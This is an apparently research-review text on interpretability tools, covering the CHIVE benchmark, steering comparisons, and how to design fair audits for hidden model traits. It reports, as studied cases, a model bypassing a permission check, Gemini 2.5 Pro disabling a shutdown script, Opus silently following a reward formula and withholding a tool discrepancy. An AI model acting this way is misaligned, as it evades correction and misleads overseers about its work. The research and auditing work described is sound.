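The researchers needed many behaviours with causes they could check, so they built a pipeline called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses from a target model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours. For each one, it edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses per edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

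For example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference, so the input names were misleading Gemma.

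Opus also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but the researchers use only the measured outcomes as ground truth. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. False claims are hard to recognise because Opus had judged each of them plausible enough to test. The researchers removed claims with vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

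### No tool beat the transcript

A second model, the predictor, reads the transcript and a claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the transcript-only baseline, it has nothing else to go on. In the other conditions, it can make up to five calls to one tool:

- An activation oracle answers a question about a stretch of the transcript that the predictor chooses.
- An NLA describes the activations at up to 32 token positions per call.
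- An SAE lists the labels of the 15 most active features at up to 32 positions per call.

The predictor can't edit the prompt or steer the target, since that would come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict.

These are the AUCs for claims about Gemma-3-27B, with three different models as the predictor:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
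| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and the NLA and SAE made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with Qwen3-8B either, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering.

Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to get better results from the tools, but none produced an improvement. They rewrote the prompts by hand and had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. They varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of positions per call from 16 to 64. For short transcripts, they gave the predictor the NLA's description of every token. They also repeated the test on all 4,433 Gemma claims, including those they had filtered out.

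The transcript might already contain all the usable information, which would leave the tools no room to help. The researchers say the highest achievable score is unknown. But Opus 4.8 had room to improve on at least the Qwen claims with vague mechanisms, which the main test excludes. On those claims, Opus reached an AUC of 0.822 by reading the transcript, while a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to predict how prompt edits affect its own behaviour reached 0.848.

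The fine-tuned Qwen did not seem to use special knowledge of itself. A Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same claims about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. Li and colleagues had found that the same two models were clearly better at predicting themselves than each other, but only for the effect of hints on multiple-choice answers. The researchers do not know why the results differ. A wider range of behaviours may require more training data before such an advantage appears.

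### Descriptions without causes

The tools reversed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8–16% of claims, usually to "this edit will have no effect". With the NLA, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so overall accuracy changed little.

The NLA's descriptions helped the predictor in one case and misled it in another. In the first, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions repeated this idea at every token of the explanation and never mentioned decompilers. The predictor correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. In the second, Gemma used the Twitch channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions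 were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but not the link between them. A judge model checked the NLA descriptions for 479 claims whose edit had changed the behaviour and found the cause stated outright for only three (0.6%). The figure rose to 1.2% when the judge read the descriptions of every token instead of only those the predictor had chosen.

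Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by just 0.001, so the transcript already contained almost all the useful information in them.

### Why auditing games are different

The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find traits that researchers deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning adds something unrelated to the conversation to the activations. If a model is trained to hide the word "moon", for example, an investigator can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the text. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of a behaviour is usually part of the prompt, so it does not stand out from the prompt's other concepts, and the investigator learns nothing new when a tool reports it.

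One could reply that the test requires information that a single activation need not contain. An activation is the state a model reached on one prompt, but the model's response to a different prompt also depends on its weights. Suppose two models both compute an internal value of 6. The first answers "yes" if the value is above 0, and the second if it is above 5. Lowering the value to 3 changes only the second model's answer, but one could not predict this difference from the original value alone.

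The researchers think this explanation is possible. If it is correct, answering causal questions would require access to the model's weights or circuits. Alternatively, the information may be present but missing from the current tools' output, or predictors may need to use the tools differently. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the NLA improved results on their test with misleading hints, which is consistent with any of these explanations. Training the tools on CHIVE's claims would help distinguish between the explanations.

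Even if the reply is right, it limits how people should use the tools. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues discuss system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. In one system card, the developer reports that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it viewed the bypass differently, which is a claim about cause. The researchers recommend treating such claims as only suggestive when they rest on these tools. They add that the behaviours in system cards are often more sophisticated than those in their test, and might be easier to read from activations.

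Supporters of NLAs often say the tools are for generating hypotheses, which this test does not measure. Karvonen and colleagues therefore looked at the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to suggest a cause. They described each behaviour to older Claude models and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the NLA's suggested cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. For the Russian replies to English prompts, Opus 4.1 listed it in the first three in 10 of 10 attempts and Opus 4.5 in 6 of 10. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have helped the models a little. But if good hypotheses are this easy to get, finding out which one is right is the harder task.

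### Three ways to make a steering vector

Steering tests a cause directly by changing an activation and observing what the model does. The usual method adds a vector v to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and each family of methods supplies its own v.

With labelled examples, v can be the difference of means or the weights of a linear probe. These can behave very differently, and weights that cancel interference when used to read an activation can have unwanted effects when added to it. In the two-dimensional example, a probe with weights (1, −0.75) detected "about France" without responding to "French cooking", but adding those weights to an activation would push it away from food as well as towards France.

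With an SAE, v is a feature's decoder direction, d. Some researchers instead fix the feature's weight at a chosen value c, which amounts to adding (c − z)d, where z is the feature's original weight.

With an NLA, the researcher edits the explanation. If e is the original explanation and e′ the edited one, the reconstructor (AR) turns each into an activation, and the difference gives the direction:

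Δ = AR(e′) − AR(e)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

### The AxBench ranking

AxBench compared steering methods on the same 500 concepts per layer that it used for detection. Wu and colleagues had each steered model follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into its response. A judge model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single 0 makes it 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the best steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

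These are the average scores over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Steering score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 |
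| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Telling the model to include the concept steered it best. The linear probe was among the worst methods for steering, although it was one of the best for detection. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. ReFT-r1 steered much better than the other single-direction methods, probably because it is trained both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

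Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction. In the earlier layers, too much steering also made their responses express the concept less well.

### Choosing features that steer

The poor SAE scores could mean that the dictionaries lack good steering directions, or that the researchers picked the wrong ones. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether dictionaries with better labels also steer better in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026). They trained 90 SAEs across three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on how well its labels predicted when features were active and how well its features steered the model in an AxBench-style test.

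They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the ranking of dictionaries by label quality agreed with the ranking by steering performance. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of dictionary pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, with a tau of 0.54. Among dictionaries with about 520 or more active features per token, tau was slightly negative and compatible with zero.

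This comparison is between whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one from the same dictionary.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's probabilities for the next token. This raised the steering score by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, from Arad and colleagues (2025). A feature's effect on the output was a much better guide to steering than its label, and among the selected features, label quality was no longer linked to steering.

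In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) go further and claim that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They replaced the existing feature labels with topic tags from users' posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" was labelled "baseball". They dropped features with little effect on the output, kept the 50 best matches for each site, and used them to steer Gemma-2-9B.

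On several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench and far above the SAE scores that Wu and colleagues had reported, but still below prompting. The improvement is probably real, because randomly chosen features with their old labels scored about as low as SAE features had in AxBench. On the rating for including the concept, the new labels also closed most of the gap to prompting.

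The comparison with LoRA is much weaker. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their topics than on AxBench's, possibly because "baseball" is a simpler concept than many automatically written feature labels, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Their method also keeps the concepts for which the dictionary has a good feature, whereas the AxBench researchers set the concepts in advance. A closer test would compute a difference-of-means direction for the same topics from the same tagged posts.

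Wu and colleagues write that they chose the steering strength separately for each concept, contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's suggestion that they were unfair to SAEs by using one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more data to choose the strength, with 15 responses at each setting compared with 5 for Wu and colleagues.

Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, even with better features, and consider it less useful in production than in research. They value it mainly as a way to check labels. If steering with a feature makes the model write about baseball, the feature's association with baseball is more than an accident of the dataset.

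### When a label fails at another strength

A single steering run can still be a misleading check on a feature's label. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that was labelled for "as an AI" disclaimers, based on the texts that activated it most. When asked about itself, the unsteered model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of responses. Adding the feature's direction should have produced more of them, but at high strength there were none, and at medium strength the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. Subtracting the direction of a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B made that model switch to speaking as "we". The label described when the feature was active but did not predict what steering would do.

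Suppressing several features together can also have effects that suppressing any one of them does not. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three at once produced sentences with placeholders where the content should have been in 7 of 72 responses, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the activations were changed by a similar amount in random directions.

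Standard checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, missed some steered responses whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A search through the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a better check found no other clean switches like the philosopher's voice. This does not show that such switches are rare, because the steering strengths that change Qwen's style also damage its text.

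### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLA steering on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break after "grab it" already mentioned a rabbit. This suggested that Opus had planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then steered Opus at the line break with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time. Some of the other responses were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

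The experiment shows that changing the activation at the line break can change a word several tokens later, and that the AR turns the edited text into a useful direction. It is weaker evidence that Opus had planned the rhyme. The edited description contained the word "mouse", so steering may simply have made that word more likely. When the researchers, instead of adding a direction, replaced the activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus's rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

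The formula also rescales Δ to a fixed length, which hides how much the edit changed the reconstruction. Denamganaï found that changing one word rotated a reconstruction by only 1.6°. If Δ is at right angles to the activation, steering with α = 0.5 rotates the activation by about 27°, however small the original difference was. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the edited words mattered much to the reconstruction.

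A second experiment avoids the problem of naming the desired output. The user asks for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a formula that rewards even ones. Without the formula, Opus always gives an odd number. With it, Opus almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the token that closes the formula so that they described a penalty for even numbers. Steering with this edit at that one token produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

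The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the vector must have affected something that comes before the choice of number, rather than just promoting a word from the edited text. But a random vector is a weak control, because the edit might have conveyed a general sense of "avoid this" without changing what Opus represented about the reward. Editing the description to say that odd numbers are penalised would help to distinguish these two explanations, because it should push the answers back towards even numbers.

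The behaviour is also fragile. It changes with the size of the reward and technical details of how the model runs, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. They did not aim to outperform other steering methods, so neither experiment shows how NLA edits would rank on AxBench.

### Tracing a cause with an attribution graph

Steering tests one suspected cause at a time. Dictionaries offer another approach, the attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributed to a particular output. The estimates come from gradients, much as in Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method. In the simplest version, a feature with weight z and direction d contributes about

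z (g · d)

where g is the gradient of the output's score with respect to the activation. Repeating the calculation between earlier and later features links them into a graph that leads from the prompt to the answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph to check a hypothesis from an NLA. A user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

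The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had computed 491 while reading the problem and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The graph supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were active on the original problem, before Opus called the tool, and a feature for "ends with 92" was active on the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends with 91" features contributed more.

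The graph compared the influence of two possible sources, which the descriptions did not. The hypothesis itself was easy to find. When Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both models named the same cause as their first guess in all 10 attempts.

The NLA's descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the number. The researchers took this to mean that Opus had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph cannot show which interpretation is right, because it traces only where the number came from.

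An attribution graph can include only features that the dictionary has learned, and its gradients describe the effect of small changes. Suppressing the "ends with 91" features and checking whether Opus then reports 492 would test the explanation more directly.

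## Designing a fair comparison

The result of a comparison between SAEs, probes and translation methods often depends on its setup. For example, SAE probes lost more than half of their apparent advantage once the competing probes could also use every token. The six steps below reduce the risk that the setup skews the result. Each step includes a choice, the reason for it and a sign that something went wrong.

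### Step 1: Fix the question and how to check the answer

Write down the question that every method has to answer, and decide what would make an answer true. Denamganaï distinguishes three kinds of truth:

- Claims about the input, such as "the user asks about trademark compliance". Anyone can check these against the transcript.
- Claims about the stored state, such as "this activation encodes the user's native language".
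- Claims about the computation, such as "the model is planning to rhyme with 'grab it'".

Only claims about the input can be checked against an answer that is already known. To test claims about the stored state, a researcher can create the answer, for example by adding a known vector to the activations. To test claims about the computation, a researcher can measure what happens after an intervention, as the CHIVE pipeline did by editing prompts.

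Lamsiyah and colleagues set out how much evidence different claims about SAE features need. The same standards work for probes and written explanations:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | It fits a few selected examples | It also excludes similar texts on which the feature is inactive |
| The method predicts a property | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new kinds of data, against a baseline with the same labels |
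| The feature has a role in the computation | It is active when the behaviour occurs | Interventions that rule out reconstruction error and other pathways |
| The method controls behaviour | A few successful examples | A comparison with equally tuned methods that includes side effects |

Explanations published by human experts can be wrong, so they are an imperfect answer key. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that works out what individual attention heads and MLPs do in a given task, and compared its explanations with those in six published analyses. One analysis had described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which should attend mainly to the token just before the current one. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to that token only 42% of the time. An agent that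 described this head differently would have received a lower score, perhaps unfairly.

This step has gone wrong if a researcher tests for one kind of truth but draws a conclusion about another. For example, they might test whether descriptions name the topic of a text, then report that the descriptions reveal the model's plans.

### Step 2: Choose cases the transcript does not settle

A fair comparison gives every method the transcript and uses cases in which the transcript alone does not settle the answer. When the transcript does settle it, activations can't add to what an ideal reader already knows. Denamganaï points out that his own test has this limitation. Every false statement in the test contradicts the conversation, so the test could not have revealed an advantage for activations even if one existed.

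One way to build suitable cases is to keep the visible text the same and vary the model's internal state, for example with a weak steering vector. Another is to start with a large set of cases and remove those that a strong model answers correctly from the transcript.

Filtering out questions that a transcript reader answered correctly can bias the comparison. Suppose the reader has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the researcher keeps the 50 or so that it got wrong. Reusing those answers gives a transcript-only score of 0%, but if the reader answered the same questions again, it would get about half right. The baseline therefore needs fresh answers after filtering.

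Whether a question can be answered from the transcript in practice also depends on the reader. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, could infer much more about a text's writer than Qwen3-8B. The transcript-only arm should therefore use the strongest reader the user can afford.

If the transcript-only arm gets nearly everything right, the cases were too easy for the other methods to improve on it. If every method performs at chance, the activations may not contain the answer. A probe trained on the same activations can help check this if labels are available.

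### Step 3: Give every method the same access

Match everything that could help one method apart from the method itself. Some mismatches are easy to overlook:

| What to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Model, layer and positions | The SAE reads every token and the probe reads only the last |
| Training data | The SAE's training text includes documents about the hidden trait and the NLA's does not |
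| Labels | The probe gets 500 labelled examples, while the user picks an SAE feature by its name |
| Compute and tuning | The new method gets 50 trial settings and the baseline runs on its defaults |
| Tool calls | One call returns 32 long descriptions and another returns a single sentence |
| Judge or agent | The researcher wrote the agent's instructions with one tool in mind |

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), who steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in a chosen language. A difference-of-means direction scored 84.5 when computed from the activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE features. But the candidate layers differed between the two methods, and the best settings were at layers 20 and 25. The result favours the activation-based method as a whole, but it doesn't show that the SAE caused the difference.

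The information each method receives also matters. In another study that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, Giannetti and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to repair answers that irrelevant documents had spoiled. Their method adjusts the features towards the correct answer, so it needs that answer beforehand. Comparing its success rate with that of a method that isn't given the answer would be unfair.

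To separate the effects of these choices, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a matched study that crosses three factors, each with two options: the SAE dictionary, the rule for selecting features, and the controller, which steers either all the time or only when a detector triggers it. All eight combinations use the same training, validation and test data. The study also includes ordinary probes for prediction and directions computed from activations for steering, with the same labels and tuning budget. If one dictionary performs best under both selection rules and both controllers, the dictionary itself is probably the reason. They also want researchers to report how much other behaviour each method preserves at each level of success.

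SAE designs also need to be compared at matched sparsity. Many test scores depend strongly on sparsity, so a design may seem better just because it has more active features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) recommends training each design at several levels of sparsity, from about 20 to 200 active features per token, alongside comparable baselines.

The steering strength α is not comparable between methods because their vectors have different lengths. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) instead compares methods by how far each one moves the activation, relative to the activation's size.

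A comparison cannot give every method the same resources, because a probe needs labels that an NLA does not, and an NLA needs far more compute. The researcher can give each method the resources a realistic user would have, or report how each score changes with the budget. Prompt wording needs the same care. In one experiment that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, an SAE-based method improved sentiment classification by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 points with another.

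A method's advantage that disappears after an hour of extra work on the baseline is a sign that the access was unequal.

### Step 4: Add controls for every method

A high score could come from the question, the transcript or the reader's own knowledge. Controls remove one possible source at a time:

| Control | What changes | What it means if the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | The reader gets the text and no tool | The tool adds nothing to the text |
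| No activation | The oracle or NLA gets the same prompt without activations | Its answers come from the prompt or its own knowledge |
| Shuffled activation | The tool reads an activation from another case | Its answers are not specific to this case |
| Random dictionary | Random directions replace the SAE's learned ones | The score does not depend on what the SAE learned |
| Dense probe | A probe uses the whole activation and the same labels | The user does not need a dictionary or description for this property |
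| Direct questioning | The researcher asks the model itself, in several wordings | The user does not need to read activations to get the answer |

Each method needs at least one control that removes the information the method is supposed to read, though some controls suit only some methods. For a probe, the researcher can shuffle the labels among similar cases. A control that shuffles activations will rarely score zero, because a statement about one activation can also be true of another. The researcher should therefore report how far the real score exceeds the control's.

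If an AI agent reads the tool's output, the comparison also needs a control for the agent. Haklay and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, could reproduce one of the published analyses from memory, including the layer and number of each attention head. GPT-5, which judged the agent's explanations, had also memorised it. The agent's output never mentioned recognising the task, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the published ones.

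To find out whether the agent still relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed noise into the results:

result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

The agent's accuracy hardly changed with α at 0.7 or below but fell sharply above that, so memory alone cannot explain its performance. At the lower noise levels, the agent may have either relied on memory or recognised the real pattern despite the noise. A simple precaution is to ask both the agent and the judge for the answer before they see any results.

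Researchers also need a positive control, a case in which a good method ought to succeed. Without one, they can't tell whether a method failed because it is poor or because the task is impossible. Chanin used artificial activations to audit SAEBench and included a perfect SAE, built from the true features. When auditing a model, investigators can use a trait they have already found with another tool.

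A comparison is less trustworthy if only one method has controls. For example, comparing the SAE with a random dictionary doesn't help much if nobody checks what the NLA writes without an activation.

### Step 5: Score errors, vagueness and cost as well as hits

A fair comparison uses several measures, chosen before the experiment, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. SAEBench tested over 200 SAEs on eight measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations slightly worse but separated concepts much better. The paper also describes an extreme case in which a dictionary with infinitely many entries, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still explain nothing.

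For written explanations, the researcher should count true claims, false claims and missed facts. Vague claims should get less weight, since otherwise the safest strategy is to say little. A good test for vagueness is to pair each true statement with equally detailed false ones. For example, "the text is about trademark law" should be paired with "the text is about copyright law" rather than "the text is about cooking", which even a vague explanation would help a reader reject.

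It is hard to make good alternatives to compare an explanation with. Denamganaï first replaced words with alternatives that the NLA ranked highly, but some made no sense in context, and more plausible ones were sometimes true. Replacement words taken from other conversations could be ungrammatical, already present in the text or synonyms of the originals, so each problem needed its own filter. In the main test, a language model instead rewrote individual claims, and a judge model checked whether the meaning had changed.

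The judge had passed a validation test, labelling 97.5% of identical pairs as the same and all heavily altered pairs as different. But it found a change of meaning in only 48% of the rivals with one altered claim. The rewriting may often have failed to change the meaning, or the judge may have missed subtle changes. The validation test can't show which, because its pairs were much easier to judge than the rivals. Researchers should validate a judge on cases as difficult as those it will grade.

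Denamganaï's score is the share of rivals that rank below the true statement. Guessing gives 50% for any number of rivals, whereas the chance of guessing the true statement from a list falls as the list grows. But ranking statements within each conversation can make a monitor look better than it would be in use. Suppose the true and false statements score 0.9 and 0.8 in one conversation and 0.5 and 0.4 in another. The true statement ranks first both times, but a monitor with one threshold for all conversations would still make a mistake, because any threshold that accepts the true statement at 0.5 also accepts the false one at 0.8. The researcher should therefore also report an AUC that pools all conversations.

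A fair comparison should count the time people spend checking leads. If each check takes two hours, a tool that produces 20 leads, two of them correct, requires 20 hours of checking per correct lead. A tool that produces four leads, one of them correct, requires only eight hours but finds half as many problems. Which tool is better depends on how harmful a missed problem would be.

Scoring only final answers can also hide differences in how systems reached them. Haklay and colleagues' agent designed new prompts to try to disprove its hypotheses, while a simpler system saw a fixed set of results and answered once. The two got similar scores. Asking both to predict the results of new experiments could show whether the agent's extra testing helped.

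Haklay and colleagues also tried a score that needs no answer key to check whether an agent had grouped similar attention heads together. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. In four of five tasks, groupings that scored well also tended to agree with the experts' groupings, but in the fifth there was almost no relation. The test can show that heads belong together, but not that the agent described their job correctly.

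If the method with the longest or vaguest output always wins, the scoring probably needs to change.

### Step 6: Repeat the test across seeds and on ordinary models

Repeat the evaluation with new random seeds, and retrain the tool with new seeds too. Chanin measured how much difference each makes. To measure evaluation noise, he ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, two single runs have to differ by about 3.9s before the difference is reliable at the 95% level:

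| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with five features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Classification with one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Changing one fact by editing features | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Removing a classifier's bias, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| Disrupting one probe but not others, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

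In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Chanin wants researchers to abandon the tests in the last two rows. With 500 features removed, scores on these tests fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

Retraining also adds noise. Chanin trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the other scores, a different version came out best with each seed, so a researcher who trained each version once would have picked a winner mostly by chance.

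The choice of target model matters as much as the seed. A trait that researchers trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose naturally. Nanda and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that such artificial models, like very small ones, may have quirks that do not generalise, and they hold projects that use them to a higher standard. But researchers rarely know the right answers for ordinary models. A comparison can use both kinds of model, testing whether each method discovers trained traits and checking its account of ordinary behaviour against the measured effects of prompt edits.

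An audit also needs some models without any hidden trait. If an agent reports a secret objective in half of these, its successes on the other models are much less impressive.

A comparison does not support a general ranking of the methods if the best method changes with the random seed or is best only on models trained in one way.

### A worked example: four arms in an audit

Suppose a researcher wants to know which tool best helps an AI agent find a model's hidden trait. Every agent can talk to the model and read its replies. The transcript-only baseline arm provides nothing else. Each of the other three arms adds an SAE, an NLA, or a tool that trains probes. In the probe arm, the agent writes and labels its own examples, because a ready-made probe would reveal what to look for. A judge decides whether each final report identifies the trait.

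Suppose the baseline succeeds in 40% of 30 runs and the NLA arm in 60% of 30. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.6 × 0.4/30) ≈ 0.126

The gap of 0.20 is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. If the true success rates are 40% and 60%, an experiment of this size would detect the difference only about 35% of the time, so a researcher who finds no significant difference has learned little.

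To detect a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power at the 5% level, each arm needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. For 40% and 60%, this is about 95. Smaller gaps need many more. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385 runs per arm.

Testing each of the three tools against the baseline at the 5% level could raise the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 15%. Testing each at 1.67% instead keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of runs required to about 126.

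The judge makes mistakes too. If it accepts a share a of correct reports and a share f of incorrect ones, the measured success rate is

measured rate = a × p + f × (1 − p)

With a = 0.9 and f = 0.1, true rates of 40% and 60% become 42% and 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, so the experiment needs more runs:

| Design | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| One comparison, perfect judge | 95 |
| Three comparisons, perfect judge | 126 |
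| One comparison, judge wrong 10% of the time | 150 |
| Three comparisons, judge wrong 10% of the time | 200 |

With four arms, the last design takes 800 runs, compared with 120 for the original experiment.

More runs do not help if the judge treats the arms differently. Suppose both arms truly succeed 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct reports from each. It accepts 10% of incorrect reports from the baseline but 30% from the NLA arm, because quotations from the NLA make incorrect reports more convincing. The measured success rates are then 42% and 54%. With 200 runs per arm, this false difference is 2.4 standard errors, enough to pass even the stricter test.

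To reduce this risk, the researcher can remove references to the tools from the reports before the judge reads them. People should also grade a sample from each arm by hand. The sample can't be very small. If the judge accepted 5 of 50 reports that people had marked as incorrect, its true false acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

Finally, repeated runs on the same model are not fully independent. Suppose each arm has 100 runs, ten on each of ten models, and outcomes on the same model have a correlation of 0.2. For estimating that arm's success rate on new models, the runs are worth only

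100 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 36

independent ones. Using the same models in every arm recovers part of this loss, because a difficult model then lowers every arm's score. Adding models is still better than adding runs on the same ones.

### Is usefulness the right yardstick?

All these steps assume that a task can show which method is best. Nanda and colleagues argue that interpretability research needs such tasks. They say their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations and learned little about whether SAEs were useful. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew what a small improvement meant. They learned more from testing predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, they expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

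They recommend choosing a proxy task, a measurable problem on which success would be real evidence of progress towards the final goal, and then trying the simplest methods first. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction had priority. When they clarified this in the prompt, Gemini always allowed the shutdown, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

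Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that people can get better at a proxy task without getting closer to the goal. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that lies without writing this. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of their proposal, treats this as the proposal's main risk, because a task becomes a worse measure of progress the harder people optimise for it.

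*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher on OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Future systems may differ greatly from current models, and a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Someone who understands why it works has a better chance of predicting when it will fail. On this view, a method that performs worse than a simple probe today may still be more worth developing.

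The essay also argues that practical tasks aren't the only source of feedback, and it proposes two tests of understanding. In one, researchers use a feature's written explanation to predict its activity, put the predicted values into the model and check whether the model works as well as before. In the other, they disrupt everything outside the mechanism they think explains a behaviour and check whether the behaviour survives. According to the essay, all current methods score zero on the strictest versions of these tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress.

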